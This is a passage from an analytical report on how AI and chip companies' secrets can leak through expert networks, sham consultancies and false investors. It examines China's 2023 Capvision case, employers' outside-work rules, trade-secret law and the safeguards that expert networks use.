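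Posing as an investor would be a very effective way to deceive a real network. Investment funds are normal clients of these networks, and a fund considering a data-centre company has good reason to ask the company's former engineers about costs and capacity. The network could confirm that the fund exists without knowing whose money it manages.

Even the company receiving an investment will find it hard to trace who owns the investor. Foreign investors may send money through intermediaries or become limited partners, who put money into a fund that someone else manages. The NCSC says that some limited partners are truly passive but others gain access to proprietary data. It also says that some of its warning signs are routine legal tactics, so a start-up that rejected every investor with an offshore company or a foreign partner would turn away many legitimate investors.

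A company has more control over due diligence than over a former employee's phone calls. The NCSC advises start-ups to decide what they will share before negotiations begin, and to consider what they would lose if the investor backed out. A start-up could, for example, disclose only its total computing costs at first and withhold the breakdown by experiment until the investor has paid. It can also require a confidentiality agreement, though the NCSC warns companies to make sure it is enforceable in the investor's country.

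### How well the evidence applies to AI companies

The seized websites, the Five Eyes bulletin and Yeo's case mainly concern government and military knowledge. The investor warning is about technology companies, but the investigative services of the US Air Force and Navy helped issue it, as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced in *NCSC and Partners Warn U.S. Emerging Technology Startups About Investment* (2024). The NCSC says Chinese venture capital has focused on fields such as AI, but it names no AI company that lost data to a false investor.

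A sham consultancy could switch its focus to AI by rewriting its advertisements. Wellfound, one of the sites the 13 firms used, specialises in jobs at start-ups, so the operators already had access to a suitable audience. The AI industry would also provide good cover, because companies that supply training data recruit specialists online to write problems and grade models' answers, often without naming the lab that wants the work. An engineer who had done a few such jobs might see nothing odd in an unnamed client's request for a report on how to keep a large training run stable.

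These approaches may also be less successful with AI staff. Yeo looked for people with money troubles, and FDD says that a Chinese operation tried last year to recruit federal workers affected by mass layoffs. As with paid calls, a few thousand dollars would tempt a lab's senior researchers much less than contractors, suppliers' junior staff and people who have just lost their jobs.

The investor route is probably most dangerous for small AI companies. OpenAI can refuse a fund that asks for too much information, but a start-up with three months of cash left has much less choice. If that start-up supplies training data to several leading labs, a false investor could learn from its customer contracts what each lab has been ordering.

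## China's 2023 case against Capvision

The most detailed public accusation of espionage through a genuine expert network comes from China. On 8 May 2023, the state broadcaster CCTV accused Capvision, the country's largest network, of persuading experts to reveal secrets from a state-owned enterprise and the defence industry to overseas clients. It said that some of these clients had close ties to foreign militaries and intelligence agencies. The case involved no AI lab, but CCTV also described what Capvision's staff did when an expert refused to answer a question, for which there is little public evidence outside the Primary Global Research (PGR) prosecutions.

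### A Shanghai company with a New York office

Sources differ on whether Capvision began in 2006 or 2008. A Reuters report carried by BusinessLIVE gives 2006. So does Bob Guterma, Capvision's chief compliance officer from 2012 to 2015, in The China Project's podcast interview about the raids, *Does the Capvision raid signal a crackdown on consultancies in China?* (2023). *Capvision accused of abetting foreign spy services* (Jiang, 2023), published in the state-run China Daily, gives 2008.

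Capvision was registered on 24 November 2008, according to the best evidence, CICC's *关于凯盛融英信息科技（上海）股份有限公司首次公开发行人民币普通股（A 股）股票辅导备案情况报告公示*, a 2020 filing by the investment bank that was preparing the company for a stock-market listing. The founders had probably been in business for about two years before then.

Capvision is a Chinese company with an American office, although many reports on the raids called it an American or international firm. The English version of its website gives New York and Shanghai as joint headquarters, but Guterma says that the Chinese version does not mention New York. CICC's filing puts the head office in Shanghai and lists New York as a branch. Young reports in *Capvision Tempts Investors With Fast Growth, Fat Margins in Hong Kong IPO* that 95% of Capvision's revenue in the first nine months of 2021 came from Greater China. These facts complicate the common view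 that the raids were an attack on foreign business.

Capvision's founders came from the consultancy Bain and the bank Morgan Stanley. In 2020 one of them, the chief executive Xu Rujie, controlled 34.5% of the shares, and two funds under a single Guangdong manager held another 12.6%. The Wire China says the firm's shareholders and investors include a network of prominent people and companies with connections to the state. Prime-time television still covered the case against the firm.

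Financial institutions made up 71% of Capvision's clients, and most of its other revenue came from consultancies. An hour with an expert cost between 500 yuan (about $71) and $10,000, according to the Taipei Times (2023), and former government officials were the most expensive. Clients paid so much for them because government policy can decide whether a business in China succeeds. For example, one carmaker used expert networks to learn about plans for stricter emission standards and adjusted its production. A foreign company doing ordinary market research in China may therefore need to speak to people who know what the government has not yet announced.

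The Chinese authorities once approved of expert networks. In 2016 the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called them "indispensable" for upgrading the economy and praised Capvision's compliance controls.

### From the raids to the broadcast

Police went to Capvision's offices months before the public heard about it. Two people told Reuters that police visited the company at least once in the second half of 2022. A former Capvision client quoted in Gan and Liu's *‘Everybody is worried’* also dated the raids to late that year. AFP's *Police raids 'wake-up call' for China-based consultancies* (2023) places them in the week of the broadcast, probably because state media had only just reported them.

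In March 2023, police detained five Chinese employees of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and its Beijing office closed. The foreign ministry said that Mintz was suspected of illegal business operations. Guterma heard from people in the trade that Mintz had been researching forced labour among Uyghurs, but he didn't know what its staff had done. In April, police questioned staff at the Shanghai office of Bain, another American firm. Linklaters' *China strengthens enforcement under the Anti-Espionage Law* (2023) reports that police also took laptops and phones. The authorities published no details connecting either case to leaks through paid calls.

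CCTV broadcast its 15-minute programme on Capvision on 8 May. The same day, Jiangsu's provincial broadcaster reported that officers had acted simultaneously in Shanghai, Beijing, Suzhou, Shenzhen and other places. In Suzhou, the state security bureau had brought the local market regulator and statistics bureau. The footage was carefully produced. Guterma noticed a second camera operator behind an employee signing an apology letter.

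### The two experts

CCTV's main example was a man it called Han, a senior researcher at a large state-owned enterprise. The East is Read's *China publicizes State Security investigation into consulting firm Capvision*, a translation of the broadcast, includes details that most news reports left out. Han became a Capvision expert in 2015, although he held a classified position and his employer did not allow him outside work.

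During Han's third consultation, the client asked about a product's cost, profit margin and total profit. Han refused to answer, saying this involved trade secrets. Capvision learned of the refusal at once, and an employee phoned him to offer double the fee if he would answer the questions on a form. If this account is accurate, Han was following the confidentiality clause in his contract when he refused, and Capvision then paid him to break it.

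Han had also told Capvision that he would not work for foreign clients. According to CCTV, he then gave more than a hundred consultations, over 60% of them to overseas clients, which he discovered only by chance. Capvision withheld clients' identities from its experts, so he could not have checked.

CCTV said that Han downloaded classified material from his employer's network in order to earn more fees. A police officer put the total at nearly 5,000 files. After an assessment by the state secrecy department, the authorities concluded that Han had stolen and provided the following to foreign entities:

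| Official classification | Number of items |
|---|---|
| State secrets, "confidential" level | 1 |
| State secrets, "secret" level | 2 |
| Intelligence | 13 |
| Commercial secrets | 18 |

The 34 items are far fewer than the 5,000 files, perhaps because most of the files contained nothing sensitive or because the assessors counted many files as one item. CCTV did not separate what Han told or gave to clients from what he only took, so the number of files does not measure how much leaked through calls. More than half of the items were commercial secrets, the category closest to most of what an AI lab keeps unpublished.

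An expert speaking from memory can reveal only so much in an hour, but Han could look things up in the files he had collected. An AI researcher who expected regular calls could likewise collect and consult experiment logs or supplier contracts. That would make the leak worse but also easier to catch, because a company can record downloads from its network even if it doesn't know about the calls.

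The second expert, Lei, had worked at a postdoctoral research station that a university ran jointly with a major defence company. When he finished in March 2020, he described this work in an online CV, and Capvision recruited him. Capvision normally held calls on its own telephone platform, but in July 2020 it told Lei that the client wanted to use another conferencing service and that no Capvision employee would take part.

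The client asked how many aircraft of a certain military model there were. Lei answered, partly to show off, according to CCTV. The authorities later classified six things he disclosed as state secrets. Sidney Gilman's last two conversations with the hedge fund manager Mathew Martoma also took place outside the network's supervision, but in Lei's case Capvision allegedly arranged this.

Lei's case is better evidence of foreign military interest than the question about F-16 costs in the Lockheed Martin case. The size of an aircraft fleet is useful to a rival air force, but also to a company that sells parts or maintenance, since it indicates the size of the market, so the question alone does not identify the client. The request to avoid Capvision's platform is more suspicious, though some investment firms use their own conferencing systems for legitimate reasons such as recording.

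### The accusations against Capvision's staff

CCTV presented Han's doubled fee as one of several methods. A Shanghai state security officer said that managers of sensitive projects sent mass emails urging colleagues to phone defence companies and secretive research units, and that Capvision advised experts to answer sensitive questions with examples and analogies. According to CCTV, experts who should not have worked for certain clients used aliases and received their fees through other people's bank accounts.

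One global investor's account makes some of this plausible. The investor told the Taipei Times that a former Chinese official avoided commenting directly on unannounced policy by using phrases such as "if I were investing my own money". The investor followed the advice and made one of the firm's best trades that year.

Kaiser Kuo, who interviewed Guterma, once worked for a listed Chinese internet company and took a single call through an expert network. He had said in advance that he would speak only in general terms, but he felt that the callers kept trying to make him say things he shouldn't. Both accounts describe the kind of pressure and evasion that CCTV alleged, though neither is about a named Capvision call.

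CCTV also claimed that Capvision's staff bypassed its legal department. Under the company's stated procedure, a client submitted an outline of its questions, and the legal department rejected any sensitive ones before staff looked for an expert. An employee identified as Zhao said on camera that there were too many requests to involve the lawyers every time, so the project manager usually decided. Project managers are poor judges of which calls to allow because they need calls to go ahead.

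Guterma remembers a much stricter company. He says Capvision gave him an essentially unlimited budget, hired a leading New York law firm, and built its controls to the standard of the big Western networks. People still involved in the programme gave him no indication that Capvision had abandoned it. However, he has an interest in defending his own work, and he left in 2015, the year Han joined. Zhao and Guterma could both be right, because a well-designed review cannot catch problems in projects that staff never submit.

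The largest figure in the broadcast is weak evidence of wrongdoing. CCTV reported that Capvision received more than $70 million from over a hundred overseas companies between 2017 and 2020, in more than 2,000 remittances. The average remittance was therefore about $35,000. The former client quoted by Gan and Liu said that Capvision charged just over $1,000 an hour, so a payment of that size would have bought about 35 hours of calls.

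Overseas clients were not Capvision's main source of income. *凱盛融英赴港IPO*, Gelonghui's article on the company's prospectus, gives revenue of 385 million yuan for 2018 and 643 million for 2020, or about $150 million for those two years alone. CCTV did not say how much of the $70 million paid for calls in which an expert revealed a secret, and the $70 million presumably also covered many calls about subjects like shampoo and car parts.

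The accusation about the clients is even less specific. CCTV said that some had close ties to foreign governments, militaries and intelligence agencies, but it did not name them or explain the ties. This description would fit both an intelligence service's front company and an ordinary American consultancy that also advises the Pentagon.

### What the courts tested

Only the cases against individual experts are known to have reached the courts. CCTV reported that Han received six years in prison for stealing, gathering and illegally providing state secrets and intelligence to foreign entities, but it did not name the court or quote its judgment. It reported a charge against Lei but no sentence. Linklaters says that both men had received criminal sentences before the authorities acted against Capvision, so Lei may have been convicted too.

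Han's conviction is weaker evidence than Winifred Jiau's in the PGR case, because her appeal ruling is public. China usually tries espionage cases in secret, according to Asia Financial's *China Raids Capvision Amid Crackdown on Due Diligence Firms*. Outsiders can't tell whether Han's court examined the phone call in which Capvision allegedly doubled his fee, since the court could have convicted him for the downloads without deciding what Capvision's employee had said. Han and Lei both described their calls on state television, but a man serving a sentence has good reasons to give the account the police want.

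No one seems to have tested the claims about Capvision's management, its legal review and its clients' intelligence ties. Guterma said later in May that no one from Capvision had been detained and that the company faced no specific charges.

### The law before and after July 2023

According to Linklaters, the authorities acted under the 2014 version of China's Anti-Espionage Law, on the grounds that Capvision had failed to take precautions against espionage. Many reports linked the raids to the revised law, which the legislature adopted on 26 April 2023, 12 days before the broadcast, but it did not take effect until 1 July.

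The earlier definition of espionage covered state secrets and intelligence. The revised law adds "documents, data, materials or items related to national security and interests" without defining what counts as related. Linklaters suggests that companies look for guidance in draft Chinese rules on "important data". The draft's examples include source code, technical solutions and test results that affect China's international competitiveness.

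Much of a Chinese AI lab's unpublished knowledge would fit that description. An engineer who told an American fund why a training method had failed might be passing on test results of this kind. No reported case has applied the law to such a conversation, and the draft rules only indicate how officials might interpret it.

The revision also gives companies explicit duties to take precautions, educate their staff and organise them against espionage. If a company fails, the state security authorities can order it to make changes, summon the person in charge or issue a public reprimand. Capvision's treatment under the old law was similar, which supports Guterma's view that the revision mostly put into law what people in the business already assumed. But the wider definition makes it harder for a company trying to follow the rules to know in advance which questions are safe.

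Linklaters warns that a contract telling experts not to reveal confidential information would not by itself protect a firm from prosecution. CCTV treated Capvision's confidentiality clause as a way to shift blame to experts. In the United States, such clauses seem to have helped. Guterma recalls that GLG avoided legal responsibility for past insider trading because it had clearly told both clients and experts where the limits were.

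### Political signal or ordinary law enforcement

Capvision did not dispute the accusations. On the night of the broadcast it promised to abide by national security rules. Two days later it said it had failed in its duty to protect national security, its "major hidden dangers and loopholes" had caused serious harm, and it was setting up a compliance committee. A Chinese company under investigation by state security had little choice but to say this, so the apology is weak evidence that the accusations were true.

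Foreign businesses were more interested in why the authorities had publicised the case. The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China said the crackdowns sent "a worrying signal". The American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai asked officials to explain more clearly where companies could conduct due diligence.

Some analysts saw the raids as a message to the West. Ji Feng, a commentator quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China targets foreign-linked consultancy firm for ‘endangering national security’* (2023), called them a bargaining chip. Another commentator, Ma Ju, thought that the Communist Party wanted total control over economic information and was targeting consultancies because their data was fairly reliable. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Taipei Times that expert networks had become a more likely target after the United States tightened its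 restrictions on chip exports to China in October 2022.

The timing suggests that the case was meant as a signal. After dealing with Capvision quietly for about six months, the authorities chose to publicize the case in a prime-time broadcast soon after the new law passed. Other sources of information were closing too. Wind, a Chinese financial data company, had recently stopped giving overseas clients detailed data on domestic companies. Asia Financial, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that American think-tank studies of sensitive Chinese practices had partly triggered these restrictions.

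Guterma argues that the press ignored what the experts had allegedly done. He says that if someone in the United States sold military secrets through an expert network, the FBI would surely raid the network's offices too. China's foreign ministry also described the raids as normal law enforcement. Cameron Johnson, a Shanghai consultant quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese Communist Party’s mouthpiece issues national security warning to foreign firms*, said the United States and the European Union were introducing similar requirements.

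This is a good argument about Lei, because most countries would prosecute a defence researcher who gave a foreign client secrets about military aircraft. It is weaker for Han's first refusal, because in most countries an employee who revealed a product's profit margin would have to worry about the employer and perhaps a trade-secret case, not state security police.

Guterma also notes that the government had spent the previous three years disciplining Chinese companies in finance, private tutoring and video games, so consultancies may just have been next. He accepts that the broadcast was meant to change the whole industry. The authorities could therefore have publicised real leaks for political reasons, since a real leak would have made the warning more convincing.

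### What clients and other networks did next

Investors reacted within weeks. A manager at one Asian hedge fund told the Taipei Times that the fund had suspended its use of Capvision and banned staff from speaking to experts in sensitive industries such as defence and chipmaking. Another fund stopped using every expert network in China. Many experts cancelled scheduled calls, according to an analyst at an American bank, and employees of state-owned companies became reluctant to share any data with foreigners.

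The fund's list included chipmaking even though neither of CCTV's two examples came from a chip company. The fund had to guess which industries the authorities cared about, and a fund that guesses cautiously also gives up lawful calls. Nobody seems to have measured whether the crackdown blocked more leaks or more ordinary research.

Inex One's *Capvision and expert network compliance* reports that CICC, the bank that had once prepared Capvision for a listing, cut ties with the company, and that the expert networks AlphaSights and Third Bridge slowed their hiring in China. Inex One advertised its own compliance service in the article, so it had a reason to make clients nervous, but its account fits what the hedge funds said.

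GLG began laying off staff in China in May. Today in the Markets' *GLG scales back in China as Beijing zeroes in on due diligence*, a repost of a Financial Times report, quotes a source close to GLG saying the cuts were in line with a worldwide reduction of about 3.5%. Another person said GLG had been hiring and had moved into bigger offices in Shanghai as recently as March, which suggests the raids had at least some influence on the cuts. The same person said GLG had tightened its compliance checks after the raids. Greater China had provided only 6.8% of GLG's revenue in the first half of 2021, so being careful there put little of the company's revenue at risk.

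Mintz pulled out of mainland China. The American research company Forrester closed its China office, attributing the closure to a global restructuring. Third Bridge, which has operated on the mainland since 2009, stayed and later published advice about working under closer scrutiny. Its chief legal officer, Caulfield, contributed to *Geopolitical risk management*.

On 3 October 2023, Capvision announced that regulators considered its "rectification" complete. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *Chinese government says consulting firm Capvision's 'rectification' complete* (2023), the company said it had found its shortcomings and built a more complete compliance system. The reported parts of the statement do not specify the changes, such as whether lawyers now reviewed every project or whether experts could find out that a client was foreign. Chen's *As China’s Capvision probe ends, foreign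 investors remain skittish* (2023) found that investors still doubted whether their operations in China were safe.

That announcement is the last known official step in the case. It is hard to say whether China has since prosecuted experts from AI or chip companies for similar calls, because secret trials would hide many such cases. Han's case became widely known only because state television broadcast it.

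### How Chinese and American concerns compare

Chinese and American officials have much the same fear that a foreign government will pay insiders through a business that hides who is asking. American agencies have mostly issued warnings and acted against sham consultancies, while China acted against Capvision, a real expert network.

| | China's case against Capvision | US warnings and cases |
|---|---|---|
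| Feared client | Overseas companies with ties to foreign governments, militaries or intelligence agencies | Foreign intelligence services, particularly China's |
| Protected information | State secrets, intelligence and commercial secrets | Classified information and companies' own secrets |
| Evidence published | Television interviews with police, staff and two experts; no client named | A pamphlet, the Lockheed Martin case, claims from an FBI affidavit, and Dickson Yeo's guilty plea |
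| Action taken | Raids in at least four cities, ordered changes at Capvision, and prison for at least one expert | Warnings to staff, 13 seized websites, and prison for Yeo |

The American and Chinese governments treat the networks differently. The American pamphlet on expert networks did not accuse any network of helping spies, but CCTV blamed Capvision itself, and the People's Daily wrote of "zero tolerance" for consultancies that target experts in sensitive industries. Yet no one at Capvision is known to have gone to prison, while an American court jailed PGR's vice president of sales for his part in insider trading.

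The comparison is weakest on what counts as a secret. Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, notes that China defines state secrets very loosely and often brings national security charges against journalists, lawyers and activists over material they posted online. The state also owns many of China's largest companies, so a question about a manufacturer's costs can also be a question about state business. American law protects companies' secrets too, but mostly keeps them separate from classified information, and an employee can usually tell which of the two a client is asking for.

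If an engineer at an American AI lab and one at a Chinese lab each tell a foreign fund how many chips their employer has, both may face a trade-secret claim. The engineer at the Chinese lab could also face an espionage investigation if officials decide that the number concerns national security. An American fund comparing the two labs therefore takes a greater risk when it asks about the Chinese one, and the person who answers takes a greater risk than the fund.

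## What employers and expert networks forbid, and whether it works

An engineer invited to a paid call must follow two sets of rules, her employer's and the expert network's. These rules can protect ordinary commercial secrets that no espionage law would cover. But both rely mostly on the engineer to recognise the problem and turn down the money.

### What employers publish

Several companies that make AI chips or build large models publish their rules on outside work, including Nvidia in *Our Code* (2023), AMD in *Worldwide Standards of Business Conduct* (2021), Microsoft in *Achieving our mission*, and TSMC, Google and Meta (2026) in their codes. Alphabet's *Code of Conduct* refers employees of subsidiaries to their own employer's code, so Google's staff follow Google's. AMD now calls its rules the Global Code of Conduct, according to its *Governance Documents*, and may have changed the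 2021 wording.

| Company | Outside consulting | Talking to investors and analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Staff use a preapproval process | Only authorised spokespeople may discuss Nvidia's business |
| AMD | Banned for customers, competitors and suppliers; a director or vice president must approve other work | Only the chairman, chief executive, finance chief and investor relations staff may speak for AMD |
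| TSMC | Staff declare activities that compete with TSMC or interfere with their jobs | General duty of confidentiality |
| Google | Staff avoid advisory roles with competitors or partners that could harm Google | General duty of confidentiality |
| Microsoft | Staff make sure the work does not harm Microsoft or break their agreements | Staff refer analysts to investor relations |
| Meta | Staff get approval before they start | General duty of confidentiality, and a ban on tips that others could trade on |

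Nvidia's and TSMC's rules do not mention expert networks, and the other companies' rules on outside work are just as general. The rule that comes closest is Nvidia's ban on discussing its business with "investment research firms" and the "financial community". That clearly covers hedge funds but may not cover a consultancy working for a rival chipmaker, so an employee who took the rule literally could think a call with the consultancy was allowed. She would still need preapproval for the consulting and have to keep Nvidia's secrets.

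AMD had the strictest rule, a ban on outside work for its customers, competitors and suppliers "under any circumstance". But an employee can't tell whether a call for an undisclosed client would break the rule. Her only safe choice is to refuse every such call, which AMD did not say explicitly.

Meta has the most useful rule for paid calls. It covers consulting for any organisation, and staff must wait for a decision before starting rather than judge conflicts of interest themselves. Facebook's *Code of Conduct* (2019) required approval only for consulting for competitors and business partners, though a separate rule stopped staff from discussing the company with investors. Meta's newer list of possible conflicts also includes paid coaching for job interviews and paid advisory roles with firms that arrange such coaching, so the company could easily add a rule for expert networks.

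A TSMC employee could argue that a one-hour call on a Sunday neither competes with the company nor interferes with her job, and so needs no declaration. Senior staff must declare conflicts every year, and vice presidents can require the same of employees in purchasing, sales and other sensitive jobs. This choice of staff is sensible, since Mark Longoria and Daniel DeVore, who sold chip and computer makers' figures through Primary Global Research (PGR), both worked in supply or purchasing. But a yearly form would have caught them only if they had filled it in honestly.

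Outsiders can't always read a company's detailed rules on outside consulting, even when its code of conduct is public. Microsoft publishes the short version in the table but marks its detailed Outside Work Policy "internal only", so a network would have to ask a Microsoft engineer or the company whether she may take calls. Nasdaq requires the companies it lists to publish a code of conduct, but this doesn't apply to OpenAI, which has no listed shares.

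### What still binds someone who has left

Rules on outside work end with the job, so a former employee doesn't need anyone's approval to take a call, but her duty of confidentiality continues. Microsoft expects staff to keep its secrets after they leave, and Meta tells departing employees to take no confidential information with them and to return at once anything they take by accident. A former employee can't return what she remembers, so the company depends on her promise not to repeat it on an expert call.

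Trade-secret law backs up that promise. Since 2016, an American company has been able to sue in federal court over a stolen secret, generally within three years of when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most American states' laws, also includes expensive research showing that a process does not work among the things that can be trade secrets. A lab's list of nine failed training methods could therefore be a trade secret even though the lab will never use any of them.

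The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes the most serious cases crimes. Disclosing a trade secret while intending or knowing that it will benefit a foreign government or its agent carries up to 15 years in prison. Stealing one for anyone else's commercial benefit carries up to 10.

Suppose a former engineer describes a secret training method to an undisclosed client, which is actually a front for a foreign ministry. If she believed she was advising a pension fund, prosecutors would struggle to prove the first offence. They could still pursue the second by showing that she intended someone other than the lab to profit and knew the lab would be harmed. Whoever ran the front would be guilty of much more, but would probably be abroad and hard to prosecute.

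Export controls apply to some technical knowledge whether or not it is a company secret. AMD warned its staff that they may not transfer certain technology to particular countries or to their citizens or permanent residents, and that a conversation can count as a transfer. US rules can cover AMD's technology even in conversations held entirely outside the United States. The rules exempt information that is already public, and questions about budgets or staffing don't usually involve technology.

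A chip designer asked about export-controlled technology on an expert call would need to know the listener's nationality before answering, but calls for undisclosed clients are set up so that she doesn't know who is listening. Promising to keep her former employer's secrets would not solve this, because a design method she learned elsewhere might also be controlled.

### Skill or secret

The law lets people use the skills they learned in one job at the next. California, where many of the leading labs have their headquarters, also voids most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor after they leave. An engineer there can quit one lab and immediately join a rival, as long as she doesn't take the first lab's secrets with her.

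Suppose a former AI lab employee spent three years keeping large training runs stable. She learned to read the graph of a model's errors, to tell a software bug from bad data, and to restart a run without losing a week's work. She can teach these skills to a client, even though her former employer paid for the mistakes she learned from. She also knows that the lab's runs stopped crashing when it halved one setting after two trillion tokens. That fact is a trade secret if the lab took reasonable care to protect it and gains from rivals not knowing it.

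Most questions fall somewhere between the two. A client might describe its own plan for a training run and ask the expert whether she sees anything wrong with it. She says she would worry about the third stage. She might be applying general experience, or she might remember that her former lab tried the same thing and lost a month. Either way, the client hears the same answer and, if it trusts her, learns roughly the same thing.

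A practical test, though not a legal one, is whether the expert could justify her answer to a competent engineer without mentioning what happened at the lab. If her only reason is that the lab tried it, she should not answer.

Employers draw the line more strictly. Google gives staff the example of a friend at a charity who asks how to improve its website's search ranking. Employees may share tips from public articles, but not tips that Google hasn't published. AMD treated any non-public information about its business as confidential. These rules are easy to follow, and current employees can ask a lawyer when they are unsure. Applied to former employees, the same rules could bar them from sharing much of the unwritten knowledge that legitimate clients pay for, such as why new factories usually open late.

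### What the networks ask of experts

GLG tailors its yearly training to each expert's industry and offers it in 20 languages. According to GLG's *Capture institutional-grade expertise to build and protect alpha*, a page for investors, experts complete the training before their first engagement, and GLG assesses the scope of each project before it looks for experts.

GLG sensibly lets experts end a call that strays into confidential matters without losing money. It still pays them for the time they had set aside, as long as they report what happened. According to Chinese state television, Capvision did the opposite and doubled an expert's fee after he refused to answer.

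GLG bars experts from projects about their current employer, so clients who want to hear about a particular lab will mostly speak to its former employees, suppliers and customers. GLG also keeps a database of employers' preferences, and a company can add its policy by email or phone. This may be the easiest protection available to an AI lab, but using it fully would mean writing to more than 120 networks. Many of them may have no such database, and a sham consultancy would ignore the request.

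Smaller networks have similar rules. Synquery's *Code of Conduct* excludes anyone whose employer forbids outside work. Expertwired's *Quick Guide of Key Compliance Rules* bars experts from consulting for a direct competitor of their employer. Expertwired can apply this rule when the competitor is the client on the contract, but experts can't apply it themselves if they don't know the client's name.

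GLG's *Network Member Code of Conduct* forbids experts from communicating directly with clients without GLG's written approval. It also forbids them from misrepresenting their backgrounds, taking projects outside their expertise or relying on AI-generated answers. These last three rules are partly useful against impostors.

The number of compliance staff is weak evidence of how well these measures work, because staff can't stop a disclosure on a call they don't hear. GLG claims to have the industry's largest team of compliance professionals, and its compliance page puts the team at more than 50. AlphaSense has claimed more than 75, though the companies may be counting different jobs or counting at different times.

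### Where the safeguards would have failed

The ban on projects about an expert's own employer would have stopped Longoria from taking a call about AMD, if the client had been honest about the subject. It probably would not have stopped DeVore, because the clients who traded on his answers were interested in Dell's suppliers, such as Seagate, and for him the ban covered only projects about Dell itself. An employee who buys chips for OpenAI could likewise be cleared for a call about Nvidia, then reveal how many chips OpenAI had ordered.

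In DeVore's case, somebody would have had to notice when a question about Seagate became a question about Dell's forecasts, but only he and the client were on the call. A better rule would bar employees from discussing their employer's dealings with the company that interests the client. Investors would probably resist it, because those dealings are much of the reason to speak to the company's customers.

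Written consent from an employer is a stronger safeguard because the employer wants to keep the secret. GLG requires it for written, in-depth or ongoing projects, with some exemptions. But short calls can add up, and Longoria's pay from PGR would have covered nearly 600 hours of them. If a network treats each hour as a separate short project, an expert can talk for years without telling her employer. Requiring consent after, say, the third call about one industry would close that gap, and the network could apply the limit using its existing booking records.

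Training helps people who would otherwise leak by mistake. It does little to stop people who want the money, and it can fail with honest people too. The finance manager in the Lockheed Martin case had taken his yearly security course, yet his employer's staff still had to intervene.

A post on a Harvard site in about 2015 criticised GLG for not listening in on calls and for leaving clients and experts responsible for obeying insider-trading law. GLG now gives its clients' compliance officers a dashboard that shows an expert's biography, screening answers and earlier dealings with the client. The officers can also require that certain calls get their approval first. These controls could have drawn attention to the roughly forty consultations between Mathew Martoma and the neurologist Sidney Gilman.

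But the officers work for the company that profits from the answers. The fund manager Samir Barai had staff listen in on his calls for an unrelated reason, and he still traded on what he heard. An AI lab would have more reason to trust a listener employed by the network, though the network also wants to keep its client.

Clients could also use the dashboard to impose a waiting period, for instance by requiring approval for calls with anyone who left the company in question in the past six months. A six-month wait would make most revenue figures harmless, but it would do much less to protect a list of failed experiments, which goes out of date more slowly. To protect itself, a lab would need waiting periods that vary by type of knowledge, and clients have little reason to set those on its behalf.

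The ban on direct contact is the hardest to enforce. It is meant to prevent the kind of conversation in which Gilman disclosed the trial results, but GLG can't see calls that aren't booked through it, and the employer can't see them either if both people use their own phones.

### Who checks the client

GLG describes in detail how it screens experts. The client section of its compliance page explains how GLG protects clients from receiving confidential information and keeps their plans from leaking to experts, but doesn't mention checking who the clients are or whom they are working for. GLG may well check that new clients exist and can pay, and may do more than it advertises. But the public description suggests that networks see the expert as the main risk.

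This made sense when the typical problem was insider trading, because hedge funds are easy to identify and regulators already watch them. It makes less sense when a rival lab or an intelligence service is working through a small consultancy.

A network could ask consultancies to name their final customer to its compliance staff, who would keep the name from the expert. The staff could then block a call between an AI lab's supplier and that lab's direct competitor, while a fund planning a takeover would stay anonymous to the people it interviews. Consultancies would object that they owe their customers confidentiality, and a network that stored these names would become a target for hackers. A determined spy would give a false name, but the network would then have a written record of the lie, which would give an investigator more evidence than is available now.

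### How anyone could tell whether the rules work

GLG says experts rarely break its code, but it can only count the violations it discovers, and its compliance page gives no figures for calls it stopped or experts it removed. An outside reviewer could estimate the rate better by listening to a random sample of recorded calls, if the networks and their clients agreed to record them.

The sample would have to be fairly large. If 1% of calls contained a confidential disclosure, the chance of finding none in 300 random calls would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a reviewer who found none could be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%. At just under that rate, a network that arranged 100,000 calls a year would still have almost 1,000 leaks.

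The reviewer would also miss any finding that a client assembled from several individually harmless answers. One commenter on the Harvard post, who had used GLG as a consultant, described investment analysts doing this by interviewing several people at the same company and combining what they said. The comment is anonymous, so it is weak evidence. To catch such aggregation, the reviewer would have to group the recordings by client and target company, then work out what the answers revealed together.

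An AI lab could test its own rules more cheaply. Its security team could have an outside firm invite fifty employees to paid calls, then count how many ignored the invitation, reported it, asked for approval or accepted. The test could stop there, before anybody disclosed anything. Staff might resent the deception, so the lab would be wise to use the results to improve the rules, not to punish the people who accepted. Few acceptances would show only that current staff were careful with strangers, and the test would not measure what former employees say.

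### Should AI labs ban paid calls?

A complete ban for current employees has the great advantage that nobody has to decide whether a client is a competitor, whether one hour counts as consulting, or whether a fact is general knowledge. Networks that keep a list of employers' policies can apply the ban automatically. The lab can also treat any email from a network as a reason to remind the employee of the rule. If a secret leaks, the ban helps the lab argue in court that it took reasonable steps to protect the secret.

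Employees would lose some income, which would matter more to junior staff than to senior researchers. A lab could reasonably respond that it already pays its staff for the knowledge the client wants. The loss is harder to justify for part-time employees, university researchers with a second post at a lab, and anyone whose expertise has nothing to do with the lab. For example, a recruiter who used to run restaurants should be able to take paid calls about that business.

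Investors would also lose some information. They are being asked to put enormous sums into AI, and the companies' announcements are not a neutral guide to whether the money is well spent. Investors could still learn a good deal from former employees, customers and independent researchers, though the former employees' knowledge would be older. Investors who ask current employees about their own lab are usually asking for something close to a secret, so they would probably lose little that they could lawfully have learned.

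The strongest objection to a ban is that it would push some conversations into private deals. John Kinnucan, for example, paid his sources directly, and such deals leave none of the records that a network keeps. If a ban moved one employee in ten from GLG to private phone calls and stopped the other nine from talking, the lab would still gain. If most of them moved, the lab would lose the records and its secrets would still get out. Nobody seems to know what proportion would move. But most people who take calls through a network are presumably trying to do something legal, so a clear ban would probably stop more of them than it would push into private deals.

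An approval rule like Meta's is a compromise between banning calls and leaving the choice to staff. Its weakness is that the manager who decides knows the topic in the invitation, but not the client or the questions. Approving a one-hour call may also take more work than the call itself. A lab that reviewed requests carefully would reject most calls about AI, so it might as well ban them and require approval only for calls on other topics. Neither rule would bind former employees, contractors' staff or suppliers unless the lab wrote similar terms into their contracts.

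### Keeping safety reports out of the ban

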